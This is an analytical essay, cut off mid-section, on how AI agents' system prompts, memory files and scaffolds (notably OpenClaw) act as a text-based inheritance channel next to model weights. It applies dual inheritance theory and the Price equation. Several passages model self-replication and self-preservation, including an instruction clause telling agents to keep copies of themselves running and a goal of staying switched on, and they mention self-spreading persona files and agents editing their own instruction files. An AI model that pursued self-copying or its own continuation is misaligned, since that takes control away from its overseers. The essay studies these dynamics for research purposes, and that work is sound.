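# System prompts, memory files and scaffolds as a second line of inheritance in copied AI agents

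## What is passed on when an AI agent is copied

An AI agent is a computer program that works at a task over many steps by sending text to a language model and carrying out the actions in the model's replies, such as running a command, sending an email or editing a file. People routinely copy agents. A company might start twenty instances of one agent to share out a job, or an owner might move an assistant to a new computer. Some agents also launch helpers of their own. The copy can receive the model, which a developer has shaped by training. It can also receive ordinary text, including standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and often a description of the agent's character and aims. Either can make a copy resemble its parent, and one can be passed on without the other, somewhat as human children receive genes from their parents and also a language, habits and beliefs. Whether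 the text is a separate inheritance system depends on how accurately it is passed from agent to agent and how much of an agent's behaviour it controls.

### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and they determine how the model turns input into output. Ordinary use doesn't change them. The system prompt is standing instructions that come before everything else the model reads. A memory file is text that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. The scaffold, which engineers also call a "harness", is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tools and stores its files. Tools are functions such as a web search or a command line.

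*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold builds one long text from the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions, any instruction files the user keeps, the current folder, and finally the user's message. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text again, repeating this until the model gives an answer. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the server does not need to store the previous one. The weights therefore compute the same function at every step, and nearly everything specific to this agent is supplied again each time as text.

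Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) express an agent's action as a = π(o, m, Q) in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. The action a depends on what the agent observes (o), what it has retrieved from memory (m) and its task (Q). The weights are part of π, the rule that turns these inputs into an action. Having the same weights or the same notes is therefore not enough to ensure that two agents act alike, since m or π may still differ.

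A rule file can be copied intact with an agent and still have almost no effect if the scaffold doesn't load it. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same rules and varied how the rules reached the model, over nine small tasks with four runs each. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32 of 36 runs followed the rules when the file was named CLAUDE.md. When it was named AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores, 14 did, and some of those might have complied without the file. Replacing the model in Codex with another company's left compliance unchanged at 32 of 36 runs. The rules were minor ones that models are unlikely to resist, such as an indentation style, so this comparison can't settle how models differ on weightier instructions.

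Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, divide an agent's state into model parameters, text resources (prompts, memories, worked examples, user profiles), tools, and architecture. They define text resources as working only by conditioning the model's reasoning, and tools as code that extends what the agent can do. They add that an edit to text can be reversed but a change to weights cannot be rolled back exactly, though this seems true of weights only when nobody has kept the earlier version. The system prompt, memory files and scaffold files that a copy receives from its parent can be called inherited text. They reach the copy through the text channel, and the weights reach it through the weight channel.

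### The files of one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that connects a model the owner chooses to messaging apps, files and a scheduler. Each agent has a folder called its workspace, and the documentation page *Agent workspace* lists what belongs there. The main files are these.

| File | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities, how to use memory, notes on local tools | A template at installation, then owner and agent | Every session |
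| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | A template, then owner and agent | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, manner, emoji | Owner and agent, in a first-run dialogue | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Owner and agent | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The agent, and an automatic nightly process | Private sessions only, not group chats |
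| memory/ (one file per day) | Running notes | The agent | Today's and yesterday's after a reset; older ones through search |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | Questions for the first run | A template | Once; the agent then deletes it |
| skills/ | Directions for particular tasks | Owner, agent or third parties | The model sees a list and opens a file when a task calls for it |

Versions from earlier in 2026 also had TOOLS.md for the tool notes and HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist for periodic wake-ups.

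OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is less than two kilobytes long. It tells the agent to have opinions, be resourceful and respect the owner's private life, and its last line begins "This file is yours to evolve." The agent should tell the user if it changes the file. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of several OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory setting, reports that an agent can modify all the files that go into its prompt, including its persona and operating instructions. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) finds from an inspection of the code that the model can write what the files contain, but the host software controls which files enter the prompt, how much room they get and when to shorten the conversation.

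The scaffold gives the model the startup files again on every turn. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state". The files change the model's output but, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, they add no abilities.

Even within one installation, a copy may get only part of this inheritance. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, when an OpenClaw agent launches a sub-agent, the sub-agent's prompt includes AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but not the persona, user profile or long-term memory. The sub-agent shares its parent's workspace, so it could still open the missing files.

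### Fifty kilobytes and a terabyte

*MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple computers, reports that a fresh OpenClaw system prompt has over 33,000 characters on 675 lines. About 414 of those lines come from the workspace files, and the rest come from the scaffold, which anyone can download. The workspace files grow with use, though by default OpenClaw passes at most 60,000 characters of them to the model. A reasonable rough estimate for the text that makes one agent different from another is 50 kilobytes, not counting daily notes and saved conversations.

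Weights are millions of times larger. At two bytes per number, a model with 50 billion parameters fills 100 gigabytes, and one with 500 billion fills a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, uploading the fifty kilobytes takes a twenty-fifth of a second, the hundred gigabytes about 22 hours, and the terabyte a little over nine days. An agent can normally read its own workspace, but the weights of a proprietary model such as Claude stay on servers that the agent's owner cannot copy from.

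An agent's text files can be copied without the model's weights because the scaffold reaches the model over a network. A copied folder, a fresh installation of OpenClaw and an account with a model provider are enough to make a working agent, which is why some safety researchers worry about personality files that spread by themselves and why evaluators test for such spread. The copy depends on the provider, which receives every request, charges for it, and can refuse service or retire the model. An agent that runs on an open-weights model, which anyone may download, does not depend on any single provider, but somebody still has to own or rent hardware large enough to run the model.

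### Three ways to copy an agent

Copying an AI agent can pass on both its weights and its text. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and ask whether the law should count one agent or eighteen. Inheritance raises a different problem. The copies closely resemble their parent at the start, but because they share both its weights and its text, the resemblance doesn't show which of the two produced it.

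An agent's text files can also be copied without its weights. If the copied files run on the same hosted model, the result should be much like copying both, since parent and copy call the same weights, although who holds those weights differs. If the files run on another model, the copy inherits the parent's text but not its weights. Changing the model takes very little effort. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes a configuration file in which each agent's entry names its model and workspace, so an owner can change the weights by editing one entry. The agent can also use a tool to switch the model for the current session.

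In the remaining case, the weights stay the same and the text is new. Every new customer of a hosted model creates such an agent. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own files. According to Bau Lab's page *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Flux started in a conversation with Ash rather than from a human's setup, so Ash's output helped form Flux's founding text. Comparing the six agents would not separate the effects of the weights from those of the text, because their tasks and the people they dealt with also differed. OpenClaw allows a cleaner comparison in principle, because a small add-on program can substitute another SOUL.md at startup while leaving the memory and the model unchanged.

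### Copying and rewriting

Copying duplicates a file exactly, while rewriting replaces it with a new version, usually one written by a model. Fidelity is the share of the content, or of its effect on behaviour, that survives one transmission. A copied file keeps practically all of its content, but the fidelity of rewriting has to be measured.

The files in an agent's workspace are easy to copy exactly. OpenClaw advises owners to keep the workspace in a private repository under Git, which stores successive versions of files, and to move an agent by cloning the repository onto the new machine and pointing the configuration at it. Passwords, configuration and the database of past conversations are stored outside the workspace and need to be copied separately. Even an exact copy of a file may not reach the model in full. By default, the scaffold shortens any startup file longer than 12,000 characters,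 so the end of a long MEMORY.md may be left out of the prompt.

An agent's files are rewritten far more often than they are deliberately moved. The agent edits them as it works, and owners edit them by hand. Memory systems generally select what they store, and Hu and colleagues define memory formation as extracting information likely to be useful later instead of keeping the full record. A note that hands a task to another session or person is also a rewriting. OpenClaw recommends that such a note include the conditions under which it applies, its expiry and its source, because a fact without them can lead to the wrong action later.

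A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the summarising model receives at most 160,000 characters of conversation. If the history is longer, half of that allowance goes to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages and a tenth to the oldest messages, with samples from the remainder. If the summary fails its checks and further attempts do no better, the scaffold keeps the best one available, a fallback the documentation describes as "deliberately lossy". The full record stays on disk, but pending requests can be missing from what the model sees. An owner may also assign the summarising to a different model, so that the summary is written by one set of weights and read by another.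 Codex now uses a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item along with the shortened conversation. A copy moved to another company's model presumably couldn't use that item.

OpenClaw also rewrites long-term memory every night unless the owner turns the process off. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a process in which a model decides which recent notes to add to MEMORY.md and which entries to merge or replace, and ordinary code then composes the file from the source notes. Existing entries that carry the system's own annotations stay identical to the byte unless the model chose to merge or replace them, so the process mixes copying with rewriting. The software saves the previous version and rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries. This limit applies to each night separately, so four nights of maximum removal would leave less than a third of the original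 entries.

Moving an agent to a different scaffold can preserve some of its files and convert others. For example, Nous Research supplies a script for its Hermes scaffold that imports an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md as SOUL.md but converts MEMORY.md and USER.md into Hermes memory entries.

Some systems rewrite prompts and memories to raise a score. Lin and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if it makes lasting changes to itself, without approval at each step, guided by some signal of success. Their examples include Reflexion, which stores the model's written criticism of its own attempts, and ExpeL, which extracts general rules from records of past tasks. An agent that merely appends every interaction to a file does not qualify, because nothing favours one version of the text over another.

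### Three meanings of "goal"

Writers on agents often use the word "goal" for three different things. An agent's stated goal is the goal given in its instructions. Its trained disposition is what the weights incline the model towards across many different prompts. Its pursued goal is the outcome it actually works towards, which an observer has to infer from what it does in a range of situations.

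Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, the rewards of further training on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. Training data and both kinds of reward act through the weights, and the prompts act through text. They expect conflicts among all six sources. As an example, they cite a version of ChatGPT that no one had instructed to flatter users but that had learned to do so from its rewards, to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas.

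Cloning a file copies the stated goal exactly, but the copy pursues the same goal as its parent only to the extent that its weights, scaffold and surroundings respond to the text as the parent's did. Sometimes the parent was not pursuing the stated goal either. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash was instructed to act autonomously but kept asking its human operators for detailed directions. The scheduling functions it needed to act alone were faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but Ash continued to rely on human direction after they were repaired.

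## The theory of genes and culture, and how far it fits AI agents

Dual inheritance theory, which researchers have developed since the 1970s, treats human culture as a second system of inheritance that follows different rules from genes but can be described with similar mathematics. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman wrote many of the early equations. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), they defined culture as traits "learned by any process of nongenetic transmission" (quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) later modeled learners who improve what they inherit and learners who choose what to copy.

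### Genes and culture in people

A child receives its genes once, from two parents. In their review of the field, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain that culture also passes from parents to children (vertical transmission), as well as from other adults (oblique), between peers (horizontal) and, through mass media, from one person to very many. A habit can spread through a population within one generation, whereas a gene becomes common only if its carriers leave more children than other people do.

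New variants also arise differently in genes and culture. Genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they help, but people choose among existing ideas and change them based on experience, so Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, call culture a system for inheriting acquired variation.

Genes and culture each change what selection favours in the other. In Richerson and Boyd's example of culture acting on genes, genes that let adults digest milk sugar became common in societies with a long tradition of dairying. Genes act on culture through inherited senses of pleasure and pain, which make people prefer some customs to others, though not always predictably, as the popularity of painfully hot spices shows. Selection can also act on culture directly. Drink-driving may be a mainly cultural habit, and the deaths it causes remove people whom others might have imitated. A person without children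 passes on no genes but can still have many imitators, so a custom can spread even if its followers have fewer children because of it.

### Improving and choosing

Boyd and Richerson call it guided variation when people inherit a practice, improve it by trial and error or by reasoning, and pass on the improved version. In biased transmission, learners copy some of the versions around them more readily than others. They may judge a version on its merits (direct bias), go by how common it is (frequency-dependent bias), or imitate whatever a successful person does (indirect bias).

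Of the two processes, only biased transmission needs existing variety, because it works by choosing between variants. Suppose a hundred bakers all use the same recipe, and each independently finds that the dough needs more salt. Next year every baker's recipe will be saltier, though nobody has chosen between recipes. If the bakers couldn't change the recipe, they would need at least two versions before choosing could make any difference. For this reason Acerbi and Mesoudi count biased transmission as a form of selection and guided variation as something else, closer to the idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, which is associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

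The two processes can produce the same trend. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a pair of experiments by Eriksson and Coultas, the only ones they knew of that compared the two directly. When people retold stories from memory along a chain, disgusting details survived better than mild ones. The mild material disappeared completely when people could only choose which stories to read and pass on, without altering them. Disgusting material was favored in both cases, so someone who saw only the last stories in each chain could not have told whether retelling or choosing had caused it. The same uncertainty arises when a collection of agents' files changes over time.

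### Weights as genes and text as culture

Weights are the obvious counterpart of genes, and inherited text of culture. The other parts of the theory then match up roughly as follows.

| In the theory | In people | In AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical transmission | Parents teach their children | A copy starts with its parent's files |
| Horizontal transmission | Peers imitate one another | An agent installs a skill that an unrelated agent wrote |
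| One-to-many transmission | Mass media | Every new installation receives the same template |
| Guided variation | A cook improves a family recipe | An agent corrects its own notes |
| Biased transmission | Hunters imitate the best hunter | An owner clones the agent that did best |
| Random error | Someone misremembers a story | A summary happens to omit a detail |
| Cultural drift | A village's few boat-builders die young and the skill is lost | The only agent with a useful note is deleted |

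Biased transmission fits AI agents least well, because a new copy does not choose the files its owner or parent supplies. When it is copied, it receives them as passively as a child receives genes. It begins to resemble Richerson and Boyd's active learner only when it edits a note or adopts a skill. People do much of the choosing, and their reasons for cloning one agent over another may have little to do with what the files contain.

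Weights are also an imperfect match for genes, because training is a kind of learning, and what a model learns from human writing is largely human culture. A developer can also train a later model on material from an earlier one's use. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, observes that AI systems keep acquired improvements through retraining, and compares this to Lamarckian inheritance. Both channels therefore pass on acquired changes, but an agent can rewrite a note in seconds, while new weights usually arrive when a developer releases a model.

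Weights and text affect each other differently from the way genes and culture do in people. Weights affect which texts do well, since a file that one language model follows closely may have little effect on another. Text could affect weights if developers trained on agents' records, or if owners abandoned models that handled their accumulated files badly. In neither case would the weights change through the births and deaths of individual agents, as genes for digesting milk spread through the births and deaths of individual people.

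*Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Hallgren, 2025) draws on dual inheritance theory. Its "dual-space model" divides the system into a network of agents and a store of shared tools, including ways of representing information. Agents talk and work on a fast timescale, while the tools spread, combine or fall out of use on a slower one. The model calculates how fast each tool becomes more or less common by adding selection, transmission and innovation, then subtracting decay. Hallgren predicts sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, because a complicated tool cannot spread until the agents share the simpler ones it requires. The framework is theoretical, and it puts an agent's learned parameters on the same side of the division as its beliefs and goals. It therefore describes culture among agents but lacks the separation between weights and text that a comparison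 with genes and culture would need.

### Inheritance of acquired changes

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) draws the parallel with Lamarck most directly. It describes soul.py, an open-source system that keeps an agent's character in one file and its memories in another. Menon points out that a blacksmith's strong arms do not make the blacksmith's children stronger, but calls AI agents "Lamarckian machines". For example, an agent might discover that rounding figures too early causes errors in its owner's accounts, and write this in a file that the scaffold saves. A new agent that starts from the same configuration reads the note and avoids the mistake without having made it. Menon concludes that the wisdom of a line of agents compounds, because each generation starts where the last one finished.

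The mechanism is real, since an ordinary workspace folder is enough for it, but Menon argues for the compounding without testing it. Compounding also requires the notes to survive, and Menon opens the article by complaining that summarising destroys details that no later search can recover. Anything the agent worked out but never saved is lost to its copies. The copies also inherit wrong conclusions saved in a file as easily as right ones.

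Menon overlooks the model's weights in also arguing that an agent whose memory store is deleted has nothing else to fall back on and so loses its identity entirely. Without its notes, the agent would no longer know its owner's projects, but it would keep the habits and abilities that the model gained in training, and it might be hard to distinguish from another agent on the same model. Experiments are needed to find out how much would remain, and Menon does call for tests that remove one component at a time.

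### Identical weights and interchangeable parts

Selection needs variation, and the weights often provide none. If twenty copies of an agent run on the same hosted model, a difference in weights cannot explain why the owner clones one again and deletes another, and any inherited difference among them must lie in the text. Human populations are never nearly this uniform genetically, although identical twins give some idea of it.

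Identical weights can still push all the text in one direction, because guided variation doesn't depend on variety. If the model tends to make persona files blander whenever it revises them, all twenty files will become blander, just as all hundred bakers added salt. The shared weights would have caused this change, so it shouldn't be credited to the text channel even though it appears in the text.

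An owner can also separate an agent's text from its weights more completely than a parent can separate genes from culture. Children usually get both from the same people, and adoption breaks the link only partly. An agent's owner can run one persona on five models, so researchers can test every text with every set of weights. This freedom also makes part of the theory fit agents less well. Dairying and the genes for digesting milk stayed together in the same societies for enough generations for selection to fit one to the other. A file whose owner changes models every few months has little time to become adapted to any of them, and would presumably do better if it worked tolerably well with all of them.

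Text has no effect until something reads it. Genes depend on cells in the same way, and recipes on cooks, so this alone does not rule out text as a form of inheritance. But it does mean that comparing files can mislead. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code ignored the rule file, so the file's effect was poorly reproduced even though its content was preserved perfectly.

### Whether culture is copied at all

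The anthropologist Dan Sperber has long argued that people don't copy culture the way cells copy genes. Each person who retells Cinderella rebuilds the story from memory rather than repeating it word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep coming back. Sperber attributes this to people's minds and circumstances, which make some versions more likely than others. He calls these versions cultural attractors. On this view, the story is stable because many tellers change what they heard in similar ways, not because any of them reproduces it accurately. Darwinian selection needs a low mutation rate, which Sperber thinks human cultural transmission cannot achieve.

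Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people pass on much of their culture through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, whose function may not be to copy it faithfully. Similarly, compaction exists to save space, and preserving the agent's character for its descendants is at most a side effect.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted Sperber's premises for the sake of argument and tried to show mathematically that his conclusions did not follow. They began with strong attractors, using a simulation in which each person holds a belief about the moon, represented by a number x between 0 (the moon is a being with moods) and 1 (it is a big rock). A learner who copies someone below 0.6 adopts a belief halfway between that person's belief and 0, and a learner who copies anyone else adopts one halfway between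 that person's belief and 1. People with higher values of x are slightly more likely to be copied. In a population of 200, the mixed beliefs soon vanished, leaving two clusters, and the slight preference for copying people with high x then moved the population to 1. Using the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population, they showed that this happens because strong attractors turn a continuous range of beliefs into separate types, and selection then determines which type spreads.

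Next they took up inaccurate copying. Let q be the share of people who hold one of two beliefs, and u the chance that a learner acquires the wrong one. The share in the next generation is

q′ = (1 − 2u)q + u.

For genes, the error rate u is about one in a million, so a majority of 80 per cent hardly changes. When u is 0.2, the same majority falls to 68 per cent after one generation, 61 after two and 56 after three, and it soon approaches 50 per cent. But suppose each learner observes ten people, misreads each with probability 0.2, and adopts the belief that seems more common. If everyone in the population shares one belief, learners then make errors at a rate of about 0.02, a tenth of the individual rate, so a group can preserve a tradition even when its members transmit it badly.

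This remedy is less available to agents. A copy normally inherits its text from one parent, so it has no majority to consult and the error rate stays at u. An agent that compared the notes of many other agents might regain the benefit if their errors were independent. If the same weights had produced all the notes, the errors might well match.

In their last mathematical model Henrich and Boyd asked whether a skill can improve when every copy is imperfect and most are worse than the original. All N learners try to imitate the most skilled person. The typical result falls short by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and a lucky learner may surpass the original. The average change in skill per step is

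Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Improvement requires N to exceed e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical loss is five times the spread, 84 learners are enough. If the spread halves and the loss stays the same, the number rises to about 12,400. Random error therefore helps a population to improve, because it supplies the lucky attempts, while a systematic error that everyone shares holds it back.

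This result is especially relevant to agents whose files are all rewritten by the same language model. These agents seem likely to share systematic errors, which means a large α and a small β. Randomness in the model's output adds some spread, and differences between the agents' tasks add more. Rewriting is also quick, so an owner could produce thousands of versions of a file in an afternoon, but the extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the best version.

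Sperber and Nicolas Claidière objected, as Acerbi and Mesoudi recount, that Henrich and Boyd had placed the belief favoured by selection exactly on an attractor. If owners instead kept cloning agents with mildly blunt personas, while the model that rewrites the persona files tended to make them either polite or rude, the files would settle at one extreme or the other, and the owners' preference would only help to decide which. Claidière and Sperber also argued that attraction is a matter of probability, so a belief can escape from an attractor, and the outcome then depends on the strengths of both selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi found this more convincing than the original claim that selection always wins, but concluded that mathematics alone could not settle how the two forces compare in real cases. According to Scott-Phillips, both schools accept that people reconstruct culture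 but disagree about how much this matters.

### Copied files and rewritten files

Exactly copied agents fit the selectionist side better than human culture does. Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that culture lacks a clear counterpart to the genotype, and one of their examples is someone who tastes a friend's lasagne and has to guess the recipe to reproduce it. A cloned agent receives the equivalent of the recipe, a file identical to its parent's, so the error rate u is practically zero. Henrich and Boyd note that such accuracy lets even minute selective forces accumulate over long periods. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three nested kinds of model (evolutionary, selectional and replicative), and a cloned folder fits the replicative kind, which is the narrowest.

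The model, however, has to construct the copy's behaviour from the text each time. A misreading isn't passed on as long as the next copy receives the original file, just as cooking a lasagne badly doesn't change the recipe. But if the agent saves a record of what it did as memory, the misreading becomes part of what later copies inherit.

Rewriting files favours Sperber's account. A model that writes a new version of a file acts as the storyteller, and it does so for every agent that runs on it. Copies of a model share all their weights, whereas human storytellers share a species and perhaps a language, so the copies should change the original in more similar ways than people do. Researchers have since looked for attractors in language models by having them rewrite a text many times. Henrich and Boyd's argument needs at least two attractors, because with only one the differences between files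 would disappear, leaving no variation for selection to act on.

Whether a change counts as copying or rewriting can depend on the unit examined. Acerbi and Mesoudi imagine a person who holds ideas X, Y and Z, and a learner who picks up only X and Y. The learner copies both ideas intact but ends up with a different set from the teacher's. Similarly, when OpenClaw revises its long-term memory each night, keeping some entries and dropping others looks like selection among entries, but it transforms the memory file as a whole. A study that reports the fidelity of an agent's memory needs to specify whether it measured individual entries or the whole file.

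Resemblance is also weak evidence of inheritance when the writers are alike. Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that very similar copies of a cultural item can be causally linked without the item being inherited as a gene is. If an agent reads another agent's note about caution and then writes nearly the same note, it might have written it anyway, because both agents run on the same model weights. To show inheritance through text, an experimenter would have to change the parent's note and see whether the copy's note changed with it.

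### Inheritance or surroundings

A sceptic could accept everything said so far about files and still call them part of an agent's environment rather than its inheritance. Beavers build dams that affect which beavers survive, but biologists don't usually count a dam as something a beaver inherits. An agent's notes might be like the dam, or like a manual left in a workshop for the next employee.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have considered when something a lineage makes could become part of what it passes on. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their suggestion that people and AI might come to function as one unit under selection. Rainey's 2026 article notes that tools and dams can outlast their makers and influence later generations, but typically stay part of the environment. To become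 heritable, a product must pass from parents to offspring by a stable rule, so that the offspring's version derives from the parents' version. Combinations of person and product can then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, and selection can act on them as units. Rainey's example is a society that gives each child an AI system derived from those its parents used. For the AI part, Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) requires only that someone transfer the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

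Rainey was writing about people joined to AI, so applying the test to an agent and its text extends it, but the test does separate cases that are easy to confuse. When an owner clones a workspace, the copy receives its own version of its parent's files, and parents with different files have different copies, so the text is inherited. A sub-agent that works in its parent's folder is closer to the employee with the manual, because an edit to a file there changes it for both and no separate line of descent has begun. The template that every new installation receives is also environment by this test, at least until an agent alters it and passes on the altered version.

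The fit is weaker on stability, because no rule guarantees that an agent's copies will receive its files. The owner may clone the whole folder one month and start from scratch the next, and some scaffolds convert part of what they import. For most agents today, owners can bring about inheritance through text, but it is not a settled feature of how agents reproduce.

Hosted weights meet Rainey's test less well than text does, if the test is applied evenly. When an agent on a hosted model makes a copy of itself, it passes on the model's name, as text in a configuration file, but no weights. Parent and copy send requests to the same provider, much as two beavers might use the same river, and if the provider updates the model, both change together. Weights become heritable in Rainey's sense when an agent runs on a downloaded model and the weights are copied along with the folder, so that a later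 change to the parent's weights doesn't affect the copy's.

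## When a goal written in a file can be selected

Inheritance alone does not make a goal more common. If every agent leaves the same number of copies and passes on its files unchanged, a clause found in a fifth of the files this month will be in a fifth of them next month. Selection begins when agents with the clause leave more copies than agents without it. Biologists have worked out the conditions for selection and how much copying error it can withstand, and the same arithmetic applies to text.

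### Lewontin's conditions

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) quotes the three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Individuals must differ in form or behaviour. Different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. None of these conditions requires DNA. In 1985 Lewontin reduced them to variation, differences in fitness, and heredity.

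Agents' files easily meet the first condition because agents write notes as they work, so copies usually differ by the time anyone copies them again. Copying alone would not make them differ. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model that duplicates its own weight file reproduces but cannot evolve, because every copy is the same. An exactly copied workspace would have the same limitation if nothing changed it afterwards.

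An owner who clones one assistant and deletes another meets the second condition, whatever the reason for the choice. The third is harder to meet than it looks, because clones must resemble their parent in how many descendants they leave, not just in their files. Suppose an owner makes ten clones of a bookkeeping agent for the year-end rush and never needs so many again. The clones have exact copies of their parent's files but don't leave as many copies as it did, so the files become more common once and gain no continuing advantage.

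*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) disputes that natural selection requires reproduction, and uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve through differences in survival alone. This matters for a goal such as staying switched on. If an owner has two agents with that goal and eight without it, and shuts down four of the eight, the share of agents with the goal rises from 20 to 33 per cent without any copying. The equations below can include such cases by counting each survivor as one copy of itself.

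### Heritability through two channels

Biologists often measure heritability as a slope. For agents, one would plot each parent's score on some trait along the horizontal axis and the average score of its copies on the vertical axis, then fit a straight line. In symbols,

heritability = Cov(parent, copy) / Var(parent),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much the parents differ, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far parents and copies vary together. A slope of 1 means that a difference of one point between two parents predicts a difference of one point between their copies. A slope of 0 means that knowing the parent's score doesn't help to predict the copy's.

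Suppose an agent's score is W + T + e, where W is the contribution of the weights, T the contribution of the inherited text, and e everything else, such as the day's tasks. If all the agents run on the same weights, W doesn't vary, so T is the only source of heritable differences in score.

This result applies only to differences between agents. The weights may still produce nearly everything the agents do, just as genes give people two legs even though most differences in the number of legs come from accidents. Copies that work for their parent's owner may also resemble the parent because they do similar jobs, which would inflate the slope unless an experimenter assigned the jobs at random.

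When the weights differ as well, you can't tell from a high slope which channel produced it. Suppose half the agents in a population run on a cautious model, which adds 1 point on a scale of caution, and half on a bold model, which subtracts 1. On each model, half the agents have a cautious note that adds half a point, and half have a bold note that subtracts half a point. The variance due to weights is 1 and that due to notes is 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If copies receive both their parents' model and their parents' note, the slope is 1. If the owner moves every copy to a single model but keeps the notes, the slope falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If the copies keep their parents' models but start with blank notes, it is 0.8. This assumes that the two contributions add up, which they wouldn't if, say, notes had no effect on the bold model.

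### The Price equation

George Price introduced a general equation for evolutionary change in 1970, in *Selection and Covariance*, to describe changes in gene frequencies. According to *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers have since applied it to subjects as different as vaccine escape and cultural transmission. One way to write it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An agent leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w. The quantity Δz is the average difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E is the average over all parents.

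The first term measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures transmission, which is any change in the trait on the way from parent to copy. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the first as the change in frequencies with the values held constant, and the second as the change in values at the new frequencies. The equation is true by definition, so *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls it an accounting correspondence rather than a law of evolution. It can divide a past change into these two terms, but predicting a change also requires the number of copies and the rate of error.

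Suppose two of ten agents have a clause in their instructions telling them to keep copies of themselves running. Each of these carriers leaves three copies, each of the other agents leaves two, and the owner then deletes the originals. Let z be 1 for a carrier and 0 for any other agent. The mean of z, written z̄, is then the share of agents with the clause, which starts at 0.2.

With exact copying, the carriers leave 6 copies and the rest leave 16, so 6 of the 22 agents, or 27.3 per cent, now have the clause. In the equation, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 0.16 and the average number of copies is 2.2. Dividing the covariance by this average gives 0.073, the rise from 20 to 27.3 per cent. The transmission term is zero.

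Now suppose a model rewrites the instructions for each copy and deletes the clause with probability l. Only carriers' copies can lose it, so the transmission term is 0.2 × 3 × (−l)/2.2, or about −0.273 × l. The table gives both terms in percentage points, rounded to one decimal.

| Chance that rewriting deletes the clause | Selection | Transmission | Share with the clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
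| 0% | +7.3 | 0 | 27.3% |
| 10% | +7.3 | −2.7 | 24.5% |
| 26.7% | +7.3 | −7.3 | 20.0% |
| 40% | +7.3 | −10.9 | 16.4% |

Selection is equally strong in every row, with carriers of the clause leaving 1.5 times as many copies as other agents. At a loss rate of 40 per cent, the clause still becomes rarer. The loss rate also determines the clause's heritability. Carriers' copies have the clause with probability 1 − l and other agents' copies never have it, so the slope is 1 − l, or 0.6 in the last row.

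These are averages, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh them. If the owner can afford only ten agents and keeps ten of the 22 exact copies at random, the chance that none of the ten has the clause is about 1 in 80. If only one of the original ten agents had carried the clause, that chance would be about 1 in 8.

### How much loss a clause can survive

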